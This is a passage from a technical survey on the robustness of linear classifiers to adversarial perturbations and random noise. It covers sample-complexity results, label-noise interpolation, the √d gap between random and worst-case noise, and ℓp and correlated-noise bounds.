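With 1,000 examples, the classifier is right about 98 per cent of the time, but its hyperplane is tilted by 47 degrees and is almost a third closer to the class means. Stronger regularisation would not help, because the error comes from the sample means, which differ from the true class means. If each class supplies half of the examples, ŵ already points exactly along the line between the two sample means, and a very strong penalty on large weights would produce the same direction.

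An average distance to the boundary measured on the training set, like those Fawzi and colleagues reported, can be far too high for new inputs when there are fewer examples than dimensions. With n = 100, each training input contributes about d/n = 100 to its own score, so the training inputs lie about 10.4 from the boundary on average, while new inputs are centred only 0.86 from it.

Most practical methods minimise a loss function instead of averaging. Vilucchio and colleagues analyse classifiers trained this way, with or without adversarial perturbations, in the limit where n and d grow with n/d fixed. In this limit, the norm of ŵ and its alignment with w⋆ converge to fixed values that solve a system of equations. These two values determine all the error rates. Simulations with d = 500 agreed well with the predictions.

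The results resemble those for the averaging estimator. The robust error and the consistent robust error start from the same value when data are scarce, because ŵ is then almost perpendicular to w⋆ and nearly every perturbation along ŵ is consistent. Both errors fall as n/d rises, and the consistent robust error falls faster. If the true weights can take a continuous range of values, the consistent robust error stays above zero at any finite n/d, because even the best estimator remains somewhat misaligned with w⋆. If the true weights are sparse or come from a discrete set, exact recovery may be possible once n/d passes a threshold.

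They also examined overparameterisation in a setting where a d-dimensional hidden vector determines the label and the learner sees p noisy features, with p larger than d. Over a moderate range of p, extra features reduced the consistent robust error, while the consistent boundary error stayed level or rose slightly. The robust error is the sum of the boundary error and the standard error, so it can fall without the boundary error falling if the extra features reduce the standard error enough. With extremely many features, the robust error rises because the classifier loses its alignment with the true weights, and the boundary error falls because fewer correct predictions are left to overturn. The effect of overparameterisation on robustness thus depends on both the measure and the number of features.

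### How many examples robustness requires

In the table, 1,000 examples give a standard error of 1.9 per cent, but bringing the robust error close to its minimum takes more than 10,000. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues proved in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) that this gap in the number of examples needed can grow without limit as the dimension increases. They use the two-Gaussian model with ‖μ‖ = √d and σ at most a small constant times d^(1/4). The adversary may change every entry of the input by up to ε, instead of being limited by the total length of the perturbation.

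In this setting, a single training example is enough for a standard error of at most 1 per cent. For example, suppose d = 10,000, every entry of μ is 1 or −1, and σ = 6. The weight vector ŵ = yx from one example is about 81 degrees away from μ. But the class means are 100 from the origin, so they are about 16, or 2.7σ, from the decision boundary, and the standard error is about 0.3 per cent.

As in Goodfellow and colleagues' argument, the adversary can lower y(w·x) by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Nearly all of that sum comes from the estimation error in ŵ. At ε = 0.25, the classifier learned from one example errs about 72 per cent of the time, whereas the classifier w = μ would still make practically no errors. Averaging five examples reduces the robust error to around 0.6 per cent. The theorem describes how this modest gap between one example and five grows with the dimension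 d. For a fixed ε of up to ¼, the averaging estimator needs a number of examples proportional to ε²√d for robust accuracy, while one is still enough for standard accuracy.

No algorithm can do much better, including one that learns a nonlinear classifier. Schmidt and colleagues proved that with fewer than a constant times

ε²√d / log d

examples, the expected robust error is essentially one half. The result averages over a random μ with independent standard normal entries, and σ is a constant times d^(1/4).

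The adversary needs only one perturbation per class. After n examples, the learner's best estimate of μ is some vector m, and the remaining error μ − m is as likely to point in any direction as in the opposite one. The adversary subtracts ym from each new input, which leaves y(μ − m) + σz. Given what the learner knows, this has the same distribution for both labels, so the learner can only guess. The adversary can do this as long as no entry of m exceeds ε in magnitude. A typical entry has size √n/σ, and the largest of the d entries is greater by a factor of about √(2 log d). The attack therefore works while n is below the order of ε²σ²/log d, where σ² is of order √d.

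Whether a nonlinear classifier can reduce the number of examples needed for robustness depends on the data. In a second model, every entry of the input is 1 or −1 and agrees with the corresponding entry of the class vector slightly more than half the time. Linear classifiers again need many more examples for robustness than for accuracy. But a nonlinear classifier that first rounds each entry to the nearer of 1 and −1 removes any perturbation smaller than 1, and one example is then enough for both. The extra examples are therefore needed only because of the restriction to linear classifiers, whereas in the Gaussian model every kind of classifier needs just as many.

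The growth with √d also depends on how μ and σ change with the dimension. Dan, Wei and Ravikumar (2020), in *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification*, found that the best achievable excess over the minimum robust error is proportional to d/n, multiplied by a factor that depends on how well separated the classes remain under attack. This holds for a wide range of perturbation types, including those limited in length. The table is consistent with this rate. With 10,000 examples, the standard error is about 0.09 percentage points above its minimum and the robust error about 1 point above. With 100,000 examples, both excesses are roughly a tenth as large. When ‖μ‖, σ and ε are fixed, robustness therefore multiplies the required number of examples by a constant, about eleven in this case, rather than by a power of d.

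Recent work has not removed this need for extra examples, although it may shift part of it to an earlier stage. Kumano studied linear transformers, which are simplified versions of the networks behind language models. They learn a new task from examples in their input, without changing their weights. After adversarial training on many two-Gaussian tasks, such a network can approach the minimum robust error on a new task from unperturbed examples alone, which a network with standard training cannot do even with unlimited data. But the adversarially trained network still needs more examples to predict robustly than to predict accurately.

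### Mislabelled examples

So far every training label has been correct, but real datasets contain errors. A sufficiently flexible classifier can fit every training label, including the wrong ones, which is called interpolation. If it loses little accuracy on new inputs as a result, the overfitting is called benign. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Classifiers with a Bias Term* (2025) proves that benign overfitting can occur in maximum-margin linear classifiers whose constant b is not zero, with and without label errors.

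Robustness is another matter. Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020), in *How benign is benign overfitting?*, observed that if a classifier reproduces a wrong label at a training point, every correctly labelled input near that point has an error nearby. Their theorem assumes that N balls of radius ε/2 cover a share c₁ of the data, that each ball contains inputs of only one true class, and that each has a probability of at least c₂/N. A random process flips each training label with probability η. If the number of examples is at least

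(N / (ηc₂)) log(N/α),

then with probability 1 − α, every classifier that fits all the labels has a robust error of at least c₁ for perturbations of length ε. The proof is short. With this many examples, every ball probably contains a mislabelled one, and any two points in a ball are at most ε apart.

For instance, suppose that 100 balls of equal probability cover all the data and 1 per cent of labels are wrong. About 76,000 examples then ensure, with 95 per cent confidence, that every input has an error within distance ε. The classifier can still be right on almost all unperturbed inputs.

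The assumptions are hard to satisfy in high dimensions. In the two-Gaussian example, a ball must have a radius of about 100 to hold a noticeable share of one class, and it then also holds much of the other. Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*, removed the single-class condition and the minimum probability for each ball. For any bounded region, their theorem guarantees a robust error of at least a quarter of the region's probability, provided the number of examples exceeds roughly 8N/η divided by that probability and multiplied by a logarithm. N is again the number of balls of radius ε/2 needed to cover the region.

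The number of examples the theorem requires usually grows exponentially with the dimension. Paleka and Sanyal estimate that for handwritten digits, with changes of up to 0.2 per pixel, it would require more than 10⁷⁸⁴ examples, although experiments show the effect with 50,000. A better proof cannot close this gap without further assumptions, because they constructed data on a high-dimensional sphere for which some classifier fits 1.01^d noisy examples, where d is the dimension, and still has a robust error close to zero. The classifier is wrong only in tiny regions around the mislabelled points.

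A linear classifier cannot isolate a point like this, because its errors fill whole regions on one side of a hyperplane, but fitting wrong labels can do it little additional harm. If 10 per cent of the labels in the two-Gaussian example are wrong, the average of yᵢxᵢ along μ shrinks by a fifth, which has the same effect as using 36 per cent fewer examples, all correctly labelled. With n = 10,000, the averaging classifier gives almost all the mislabelled examples their true labels, and the distance from the class means falls from 2.85 to 2.77. With n = 100, it fits every wrong label, but the distance falls only from 0.86 to 0.70, so most of the lost distance is due to the small sample.

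The damage can be much greater when the data vary little in many directions. In *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness*, Hao and Zhang (2024) studied linear regression, which predicts a number instead of a label, using the shortest weight vector that reproduces all the noisy training values. Under the conditions for benign overfitting, this vector's ordinary error approaches zero as n grows, but if the noise is not too weak, its error under perturbations of any fixed length grows without limit.

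For a weight vector w, the average squared error under an attack of size ε is at least the ordinary error plus ε²‖w‖². Fitting noise tilts w towards directions in which the inputs hardly vary. An unnecessary weight of 10 in a direction with variance 10⁻⁶ adds 0.0001 to the ordinary squared error but 100ε² to the error under attack. Classifying by the sign of the prediction has the same weakness, since |w·x| stays close to its true value while ‖w‖ grows.

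Hao and Zhang point out that without noise, the fitted vector is a projection of the true one, so it cannot be longer and remains robust. They conclude that fitting the noise causes the failure. This conclusion may not hold for every model. Donhauser and colleagues argued in 2021 that interpolation can harm robustness even without noise, and Hao and Zhang cite a proof that robust linear classifiers can overfit benignly when the noise level is low.

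Peng and Yang (2026), in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, extended the negative result from one interpolating method to all of them, for smooth functions and inputs spread evenly over a cube. An adversary can move an input to the training point within reach that has the largest error, which the fitted function has reproduced. A larger sample puts more training points within reach, so it can make an interpolating method less robust. Methods whose predictions stay far enough from the noisy training values can still achieve the best possible rate.

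A learner can therefore still be robust despite label errors if it is free to ignore them. *Geometrically Constrained Learning I* (2026) shows that for Gaussian inputs with arbitrary label errors, an algorithm can learn a classifier that is nearly as accurate as the best one in a broad class, including linear classifiers, and has few inputs close to its boundary. For a fixed accuracy the running time is polynomial in d, but the exponent grows roughly as 1/ε⁴, where ε is the permitted excess error, so the result mainly shows what is possible in principle.

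The harm from interpolation also depends on which labels are wrong. Paleka and Sanyal trained networks to fit CIFAR-10 labels from human annotators, about 9 per cent of which were wrong, and found them almost as robust as networks trained on the original labels. Random errors at the same rate reduced robustness more. People tend to mislabel unusual images, and few other images are close enough to those for an adversary to exploit the mistake.

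## Random noise and the factor of √d

The limits on robustness described so far concern the distance to the nearest point of the decision boundary, which is the point an adversary looks for. Random noise rarely points in that direction, so a rough estimate is that it must be about √d times as long as that distance to change the label. To make this estimate precise, we must specify the failure rate, meaning how often the noise may change the label. Fawzi and colleagues did so in 2015 and proved that for linear classifiers the factor of √d holds at any small, fixed failure rate.

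### Noise from a sphere

Robustness to random noise is defined for a tolerated failure rate ε, such as 1 per cent. (From here on, ε is a probability, not the length of a perturbation.) Suppose points are drawn uniformly from a sphere of radius s centred on an input x. The tolerated noise at x is the largest s for which the classifier gives at most a fraction ε of these points a different label from x. The average of this radius over the data is the classifier's robustness to random noise, written ρ_unif,ε. Like ρ_adv, it depends on the predicted labels, not the true ones.

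If ε is zero, no part of the sphere may cross the boundary, so the tolerated noise is the distance to the boundary. If ε is one half or more, the tolerated noise for a hyperplane is infinite, because at least half of the sphere always stays on the original side. The factor of √d appears when ε is between zero and one half.

### From the sphere to the theorem

A random point on the sphere is x + sv, where v is a random direction of length 1. Its score is f(x) + s(w·v). Suppose that f(x) is positive, and let Δ = |f(x)|/‖w‖ be the distance to the boundary. The label then changes when

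w·v/‖w‖ ≤ −Δ/s.

The left side is the component of v along w, the only one that affects the label. If we rotate the axes so that w lies along the first one, this component is v₁. The squares of all d components add up to 1 and have the same average by symmetry, so each averages 1/d. The typical size of v₁ is therefore 1/√d, as used earlier.

The failure rate requires more than a typical size. The directions that change the label form a spherical cap, the piece of the sphere that a flat cut removes. The probability of failure is the cap's share of the sphere's surface. If h = Δ/s is the distance from the centre of the unit sphere to the cut, Fawzi and colleagues show that

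(1/12)(1 − h²)^d ≤ share of the cap ≤ 2 exp(−h²d/2).

The upper bound equals ε when s = Δ√d/√(2 ln(2/ε)), so noise of this length is within the tolerance. The lower bound equals ε when s = Δ/√(1 − (12ε)^(1/d)), so longer noise is not. (One estimate in the proof is slightly wrong. It gives any cap with h up to √(2/d) at least a twelfth of the sphere, or 8.3 per cent, whereas in high dimensions the smallest such cap has only 7.9 per cent. The weaker bound above still holds.)

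Neither factor depends on x, so averaging over the data gives Theorem 5.3. For any ε from zero up to but not including 1/12,

max(C₁√d, 1) ρ_adv ≤ ρ_unif,ε ≤ C̃₂ ρ_adv ≤ C₂√d ρ_adv,

with

- C₁ = 1/√(2 ln(2/ε)),
- C̃₂ = 1/√(1 − (12ε)^(1/d)),
- C₂ = 1/√(1 − 12ε).

For an input at distance 1 from the boundary, with d = 10,000 and ε = 0.01, C₁ is 0.307 and C̃₂ is 68.7, so the tolerated noise has a length between about 31 (C₁√d) and 69. The simpler constant C₂ gives a looser upper limit of 107.

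The theorem's only assumption about the data is that the average distance is finite, and it holds whatever the classifier's accuracy. It also requires the noise to be equally likely in every direction, because noise that favours some directions can have a larger or smaller component along w.

### The exact formula for Gaussian noise

Gaussian noise allows an exact calculation. Add an independent normal number with mean zero and standard deviation σ to every coordinate of the input. The component of this noise along w is also normal with standard deviation σ, whatever the dimension and whatever the weights. The label changes with probability Φ(−Δ/σ), where Φ is again the normal distribution function. Solving for the distance gives

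distance = −σΦ⁻¹(error rate),

where the error rate is the share of noisy copies whose label differs from that of the original input. For example, if noise with σ = 0.5 changes the label in 2.3 per cent of draws, then Φ⁻¹(0.023) is about −2 and the input lies at distance 1 from the hyperplane. We can thus measure the distance without searching for the nearest point. For a deep network, the same calculation is only as good as the assumption that its boundary is flat.

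In high dimensions the length of Gaussian noise hardly varies. With d = 10,000 it is usually within 1 per cent of σ√d, so a draw of Gaussian noise is almost a draw from a sphere of that radius. The tolerated noise on the sphere is therefore close to

√d Δ / (−Φ⁻¹(ε)).

At a failure rate of 1 per cent, −Φ⁻¹(ε) is 2.33, which gives the length of 43 mentioned at the beginning. The table compares this formula with the theorem's limits for the same input.

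| Tolerated failure rate | Theorem's lower limit | Gaussian formula | Theorem's upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 37 | 61 | 140 |
| 1% | 31 | 43 | 69 |
| 0.1% | 26 | 32 | 48 |
| One in a million | 19 | 21 | 30 |

The tolerated noise falls slowly as the requirement becomes stricter. Even if only one draw in a million is allowed to change the label, the noise can be 21 times as long as the adversarial perturbation. The table also shows that the theorem's restriction to ε below 1/12 comes from the method of proof. The upper limit grows without bound as ε approaches 1/12, but the formula behaves normally there and remains valid up to one half.

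*Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) extended the range to ε below 1/3 for Gaussian noise. When the noise is independent and equally strong in every coordinate, the paper's constants give limits of 33 and 110 at a failure rate of 1 per cent. The exact formula makes these limits unnecessary in that case, but the paper's theorem also covers correlated noise.

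### Checks on images

Fawzi and colleagues tested their theorem on the images of vertical and horizontal lines. They set the brightness difference a to 0.1/√d, which keeps every image at a distance of 0.1 from the best linear classifier, whatever the image size. At d = 2,500, or 50 by 50 pixels, they report the theorem's lower limit, which is that the noise tolerated at a 1 per cent failure rate is at least 15 times this distance. The Gaussian formula gives 21.5 times the distance, or noise of length 2.15.

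Their support vector machines extend the test beyond linear classifiers. For the linear classifiers, the ratio of tolerated noise to average distance from the boundary was about 12 on the digits and 24 on the photographs. On the digits, the polynomial machines of degree 2 and 3 tolerated noise of length 2.15 and 2.51, roughly 11 and 10 times their average distances. On the photographs, they tolerated 0.73 and 0.89, roughly 24 and 22 times the distances, but these ratios are imprecise because the distances, 0.03 and 0.04, have only one significant digit. The cubic machine for digits was three times as robust to adversarial perturbations as the linear one, yet its ratio was nearly the same.

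Fawzi and colleagues gave no random-noise figures for the machines with radial basis functions. Such a machine often assigns one class to small pockets of the input space and the other class to everything else. Noise of any length may then move an image of the second class into a pocket too rarely to reach the 1 per cent rate, which makes the tolerated noise infinite. The definition works best when longer noise always changes the class more often, as it does with a hyperplane.

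### A random point or a random line

In 2016, Fawzi and colleagues defined robustness to random noise as the length of the shortest step along a given random line, in either direction, that changes the label. The 2015 definition instead uses noise on a sphere, fixing the failure rate and finding the corresponding noise length.

For a hyperplane, the step along a line with direction v is Δ/|v₁|. This step is at most s exactly when one of the two points on the line at distance s from the input lies across the boundary. The share of lines with a step of at most s is therefore twice the failure rate on the sphere of radius s. In the example with d = 10,000, noise of length 43 changes the label in 1 per cent of draws, and 2 per cent of random lines reach the boundary within 43. Half of all lines reach it within about 150, and random noise of that length changes the label in a quarter of draws.

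The step has no finite average over random lines, because too many lines run almost parallel to the hyperplane. The 2016 theorem therefore gives a range that holds with a stated probability. Its proof shows that, for a two-class linear classifier and a single random line, the step is between 31 and about 3,300 times the distance to the hyperplane in at least 90 per cent of cases. The exact distribution of v₁ gives a narrower range for the middle 90 per cent, from 51 to about 1,600 times. Fawzi and colleagues say the width of the range is unavoidable for single lines.

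The two definitions of random robustness can give very different numbers for the same classifier, although both are of order √d. A reported figure is hard to interpret without knowing which definition was used and, for the sphere, the failure rate.

### Long noise can be faint noise

Franceschi and colleagues wrote that because of the factor of √d, adversarial robustness is very small when the data have enough dimensions, and that this explains why adversarial perturbations are imperceptible. This conclusion also requires a limit on how much random noise the classifier tolerates. If noise with the same norm as the image changes 1 per cent of labels, the distance to the boundary is about 2.33/√d of that norm. The linear support vector machines come close to this case, but the theorem does not require it. The boundary of Tanay and Griffin's robust linear classifier lies about 35 from each image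 on average, so noise would need a norm of about 1,500 to change 1 per cent of labels. That is 15 per pixel on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, which no real image could contain.

In 2016, Fawzi and colleagues called the growth with √d a "blessing of dimensionality", but the growth appears only when noise is measured by its total length. Adding coordinates only adds noise parallel to the boundary, which does not affect the classification. The error rate Φ(−Δ/σ) does not contain d, so a classifier with a given distance Δ to its boundary tolerates the same noise per coordinate, σ, in any dimension. At a failure rate of 1 per cent, the tolerated σ is 0.43Δ.

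When the line images grow from 5 by 5 to 50 by 50 pixels, the length of the noise the classifier tolerates grows almost tenfold, from 0.22 to 2.15, but the noise per pixel stays at about 0.04, or 11 of the 255 brightness steps. Noise at this level would be faint. At 0.1 per pixel, the classifier would change its label in 16 per cent of draws at either size.

Camera noise behaves like this, because a sensor with more pixels does not have less noise in each one. Suppose a linear classifier gives a 100 by 100 pixel image the same label in 99 per cent of noise draws when σ is 0.1, which makes the picture visibly grainy. For this, the image only has to be 0.23 from the decision boundary. An adversary can cover that distance by changing a typical pixel by 0.0023, which is less than a single brightness step. Resistance to visible random noise is therefore weak evidence of resistance to an adversary,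 and the evidence gets weaker as the dimension grows, because the same distance is spread over more pixels.

### Learning to tolerate most perturbations

Because random noise is much easier to withstand than an attack, a learner might aim to withstand most perturbations instead of all of them. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022) made this the goal of training in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*. They draw perturbations uniformly from a ball of radius s and count an input as an error only if more than a fraction ε of them lead to the wrong label. With ε = 0, this becomes the ordinary robust error under attack. In high dimensions, nearly all of a ball's volume lies close to its surface, so the argument about spherical caps still applies.

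Their Proposition 4.1 uses the two-Gaussian model from the previous section, with σ = 1 and s smaller than ‖μ‖. Let v_ε be the distance from the ball's centre to a cap that holds a share ε of its volume. An input passes the test if it lies at least v_ε from the hyperplane on the correct side. For equally large classes and the weight vector w = μ, the resulting error is

Φ(−(‖μ‖ − v_ε)).

Under random noise, v_ε replaces the adversary's full reach s and is approximately −sΦ⁻¹(ε)/√d. For fixed s and fixed ε > 0, v_ε approaches zero as d grows, and the error approaches that of the best possible classifier at a rate of 1/√d. For ε = 0, v_ε equals s in every dimension.

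In the earlier example with ‖μ‖ = 3, an adversary who could move each point by up to s = 2 raised the best classifier's error from 0.135 per cent to 16 per cent. Random perturbations of the same length raise it much less. If a point counts as an error only when more than 1 per cent of these perturbations cause it to be misclassified, the error is 0.55 per cent with d = 100 and 0.157 per cent with d = 10,000.

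This gap is between two measures of error, and it does not always mean a loss of accuracy. When the classes are equally large, the optimal linear rule is w = μ for every value of ε, so optimizing for robustness does not reduce accuracy. When the classes are unequal, the optimal hyperplane keeps its direction but moves towards the mean of the smaller class. If the positive class makes up a tenth of the data in the same example, the rule that is optimal against every perturbation has a standard error of 0.29 per cent, compared with 0.08 per cent for the most accurate rule. When d = 10,000, the rule that may fail on 1 per cent of perturbations is almost the same as the most accurate one.

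Robey and colleagues describe a phase transition at ε = 0, since the penalty for robustness vanishes in high dimensions for every positive ε. With d = 10,000, fewer than one in 10⁶²⁴ perturbations from the ball move the input at least half of s toward the boundary. A learner can therefore protect against any proportion of perturbations that sampling could verify, and still have no protection against the one an adversary would choose.

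The result also depends on what stays fixed as d grows. If the noise per coordinate is fixed instead, s grows as √d and the extra error does not vanish. With noise of 0.5 per coordinate and a tolerance of 1 per cent, the formula gives an error of about 3.3 per cent in any high dimension. The proposition excludes such noise because it is longer than ‖μ‖, but the formula for the error remains valid as long as v_ε is smaller than ‖μ‖. The extra error from withstanding every perturbation persists only if the classes stay equally hard to separate. If ‖μ‖ grows as √d while s is fixed, it vanishes too.

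A second proposition gives the same rates for linear regression. The inputs are standard normal, the target is θ₀·x plus independent normal noise, and the loss is the squared error. Suppose that θ₀ has norm 1, the target noise has variance 1 and s = 0.5. No predictor can have an ordinary squared error below 1. Against every perturbation, the best linear predictor has an error of about 1.76. If the learner may ignore the worst 1 per cent, the figure is about 1.02 with d = 10,000. (A lemma in the appendix misstates the extra loss at each input. It should be 2s‖θ‖ times the absolute prediction error times −Φ⁻¹(ε)/√d, which leaves the rate unchanged.)

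Robey and colleagues also prove that withstanding most perturbations can require fewer training examples than withstanding all of them, but they prove this only for a specially constructed family of classifiers, not for linear classifiers. For that family, the number needed to withstand all perturbations grows as log₂(1/ε₀), where ε₀ is a tolerance fixed in advance. This factor is about 7 for a tolerance of 1 per cent.

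Their experiments with deep networks, which used noise drawn from a cube instead of a ball, show that training a network to withstand most random perturbations can leave it vulnerable to attack. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps per pixel, a network trained this way classified 93.8 per cent of unperturbed test images correctly. For 88.6 per cent of the images, it was right under at least 99 per cent of random perturbations, compared with 79.2 per cent for a network with standard training. Under attack, it was right on only 0.7 per cent of images, compared with 1.3 per cent for the standard network. A network with adversarial training reached 47 per cent under attack, but only 84.4 per cent on unperturbed images. On handwritten digits, training against most perturbations did help under attack, raising accuracy from almost zero to 26 per cent, while adversarial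 training reached 94 per cent.

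## Noise that favours some directions or coordinates

The factor of √d requires noise that is equally likely to point in any direction, and therefore equally strong along every weight vector w. Much real noise favours some directions or coordinates. A faulty sensor may corrupt only a few pixels, and a flickering lamp brightens or darkens the whole image. Franceschi and colleagues worked out how much of such uneven noise a linear classifier tolerates. The ratio of tolerated noise to distance from the boundary depends on w, and for some weight vectors it stays close to 1 in any dimension.

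### Other ways to measure a perturbation

The length of a perturbation has so far meant its ℓ2 norm. The ℓp norm generalises it to any p from 1 upwards:

‖r‖_p = (|r₁|^p + … + |r_d|^p)^(1/p).

The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes. The ℓ∞ norm, the limit of the ℓp norm as p grows, is the largest absolute change to any coordinate. None of these norms matches human perception. Tanay and Griffin point out that a change to one corner pixel has the same ℓ∞ norm as an equal change to every pixel.

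Each p has a dual exponent p′, defined by 1/p + 1/p′ = 1. The dual of 2 is 2, and 1 and ∞ are duals of each other. Hölder's inequality, which generalises the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, states that

|w·r| ≤ ‖w‖_p′ ‖r‖_p.

A perturbation that reaches the boundary must satisfy w·r = −f(x), and for every p some perturbation makes Hölder's inequality an equality. The ℓp distance from x to the hyperplane is therefore

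|f(x)| / ‖w‖_p′.

The two-dimensional example from the beginning has w = (3, 4), a score of 20 and an ℓ2 distance of 4. The ℓ∞ distance is 20/7, or about 2.86, and the adversary reaches the boundary by lowering both coordinates by that amount. The ℓ1 distance is 20/4 = 5, and the adversary changes only the second coordinate, because it has the larger weight.

### Uniform noise from an ℓp ball

Suppose the noise is drawn uniformly from all perturbations with an ℓp norm of at most s. For p = ∞, these perturbations form a cube, and each pixel receives an independent error between −s and s, which is a common model of rounding errors in stored images. For p = 1, the noise is sparser, with some large errors among many small ones. The tolerated noise is again the radius s at which the label changes with probability ε.

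Theorem 1 of Franceschi and colleagues states that, for small enough ε,

ζ₁(ε) F ≤ tolerated noise / distance ≤ ζ₂(ε) F, where F = d^(1/p) ‖w‖_p′ / ‖w‖₂.

Both the noise and the distance are in the ℓp norm, and ζ₁ and ζ₂ depend only on ε. For p = 2, F is √d.

The factor F comes from comparing the random change in the score with the score itself. When noise of radius s is spread over d coordinates, a typical coordinate has size of order s/d^(1/p). Swapping two coordinates or reversing the sign of one leaves the ball unchanged, so the coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance. The random change in the score therefore has a standard deviation of order ‖w‖₂ s/d^(1/p). The label begins to change when this standard deviation is comparable to |f(x)|, which equals ‖w‖_p′ times the distance. Solving for s gives F times the distance. The proof makes this precise using Markov's inequality,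 which limits how often the change in the score far exceeds its standard deviation, and the Paley–Zygmund inequality, which limits how often it falls far short.

The standard deviation of the random change depends on the size of w, not its direction. The direction matters mainly to the adversary, who can exploit the shape of w. The table shows the ratio of tolerated noise to distance for d = 10,000 and a failure rate of 1 per cent. These values are calculated from the distribution of w·v rather than from the theorem's unspecified constants.

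| Weight vector | ℓ1 noise | ℓ2 noise | ℓ∞ noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| One nonzero weight | about 2,600 | 43 | 1.02 |
| Random direction | about 120 | 43 | 59 |
| Equal weights | 30 | 43 | 74 |

A classifier that depends on a single pixel has almost no gap between random and adversarial ℓ∞ perturbations, and removing the other 9,999 pixels would not change this. For a classifier with equal weights on all d pixels, the gap is of order √d. If both classifiers have an ℓ2 distance of 1 from the decision boundary, they tolerate similar random noise, 1.02 per pixel for the first and 0.74 for the second. But an adversary must change the single pixel by 1, the whole range from black to white, while changing every pixel by 0.01 is enough against the equal-weight classifier.

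For ℓ1 noise the order is reversed. An adversary with a limited total change does best to put all of it on the pixel with the largest weight. Random noise rarely puts much of its total there, so the gap for the single-pixel classifier is of order d. F always lies between d^(1/p) and √d, so √d is the largest possible order for p above 2 and the smallest for p below 2.

Proposition 1 gives the value of F for a weight vector that points in a uniformly random direction. For every p above 1, F is √d times a constant in high dimensions:

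F/√d → √2 (Γ((2p − 1)/(2(p − 1))) / √π)^(1 − 1/p),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The constant is 1 for p = 2 and about 0.80 for p = ∞. For p = 1, F grows as √(2d ln d). The extra logarithm appears because the ℓ1 adversary uses the largest weight, and the largest of d random weights exceeds a typical one by a factor of about √(2 ln d).

With L classes, the noise can push the input across the boundary with any of the L − 1 other classes. Franceschi and colleagues therefore replace ε by ε/(L − 1) in the lower limit, although the original limit held in their experiments.

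### A small change to every pixel

Goodfellow and colleagues also based their 2014 argument for the linear explanation on the ℓ∞ norm. They noted that an 8-bit image records brightness in steps of 1/255 and discards anything finer, so a classifier should not react to changes smaller than a step. Yet changing every pixel by η, with signs matched to those of the weights, moves the score by η‖w‖₁, which grows in proportion to d if the average absolute weight stays the same. They called this effect "accidental steganography", because the score responds to a faint pattern that matches the weights even if much stronger patterns are present.

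The strongest attack on a linear classifier that changes each coordinate by at most η shifts every coordinate by η in the direction set by the sign of its weight. This attack raised the error rate of Goodfellow and colleagues' logistic regression model for handwritten 3s and 7s from 1.6 per cent to 99 per cent when η was 0.25. Random changes of +η or −η largely cancel and move the score by only about η‖w‖₂. Goodfellow and colleagues used this cancellation to explain why training on random noise gives little protection. A network trained with such random changes still misclassified 86.2 per cent of adversarial digits, compared with 89.4 per cent after ordinary training and 17.9 per cent after adversarial training.

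The label changes only if η‖w‖₁ exceeds |f(x)|, but the argument leaves out how |f(x)| grows with the dimension. Tanay and Griffin raised this objection. When they enlarged images of digits, η‖w‖₁ and |f(x)| grew equally fast, so fragility did not increase.

The assumption of a constant average weight is also doubtful. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* that typical weights shrink as 1/√d, because a network's initial weights are usually scaled to keep its signals at a constant strength. The adversary's effect then grows as √d instead of d, but the scores stay about the same size, so the classifier still becomes more fragile as d increases.

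Which of these happens depends on training. A classifier for enlarged images can divide each weight among the copies of a pixel, which leaves ‖w‖₁ and the scores unchanged. To test whether networks learn to do this, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged the CIFAR-10 photographs from 32 pixels per side to as many as 256 by copying pixels, and trained a similar network at each size. Accuracy did not depend on the size, but the ℓ1 norm of the loss gradient, which plays the role of ‖w‖₁ in a network, grew as √d, and vulnerability grew with it. Adversarial training weakened this growth, and nearly removed it when the training was strong enough to begin to lower accuracy.

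A linear classifier trained by gradient descent would behave the same way. Each update adds a multiple of a training image to w. All copies of a pixel in an enlarged image are equal, so the updates never change the random initial differences between the weights of those copies. These differences do not affect the score of any enlarged image, but they add an amount of order √d to ‖w‖₁, which an adversary can exploit. A penalty on large weights removes them. Support vector machines include such a penalty, which may be why Tanay and Griffin found no increase in fragility.

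### Correlated Gaussian noise

The noise from an ℓp ball has the same variance in every direction. A flickering lamp does not, because it changes neighbouring pixels together. Theorem 2 covers such cases with Gaussian noise of any covariance matrix Σ, scaled so that its diagonal entries sum to 1. If we multiply this noise by α, its root-mean-square length is α, and the change in the score is normal with standard deviation α‖√Σ w‖. (Here √Σ is the matrix square root, and norms without a subscript are ℓ2 norms.) The label therefore changes with probability

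Φ(−|f(x)| / (α‖√Σ w‖)),

and the ratio of tolerated noise to distance is exactly

(‖w‖ / ‖√Σ w‖) / (−Φ⁻¹(ε))

for any ε below one half. The theorem bounds the same ratio above and below by constants times ‖w‖/‖√Σ w‖, for ε below one third.

The factor ‖w‖/‖√Σ w‖ is easiest to read when the noise is equally strong in k perpendicular directions and absent from all others. If those directions contain a share q of the squared length of w, the factor is

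√(k/q).

Noise in all directions has k = d and q = 1, which gives √d again. If all the noise lies along w, then k and q are both 1, and the factor is 1 whatever the value of d. At a failure rate of 1 per cent, the classifier then tolerates a typical noise length of only 0.43 times the distance to the decision boundary. If all the noise is perpendicular to w, then q is zero and the noise cannot change the label, however large it is.

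For the 50 by 50 pixel images of vertical and horizontal lines, the best linear classifier tolerates independent noise of about 11 brightness steps per pixel. It tolerates 50 times less, less than a quarter of one step, when a flicker shifts all pixels by the same amount, because the weights are equal and the shift therefore lies exactly along w. Noise that leaves the sum of the pixels unchanged does not affect the classifier's output.

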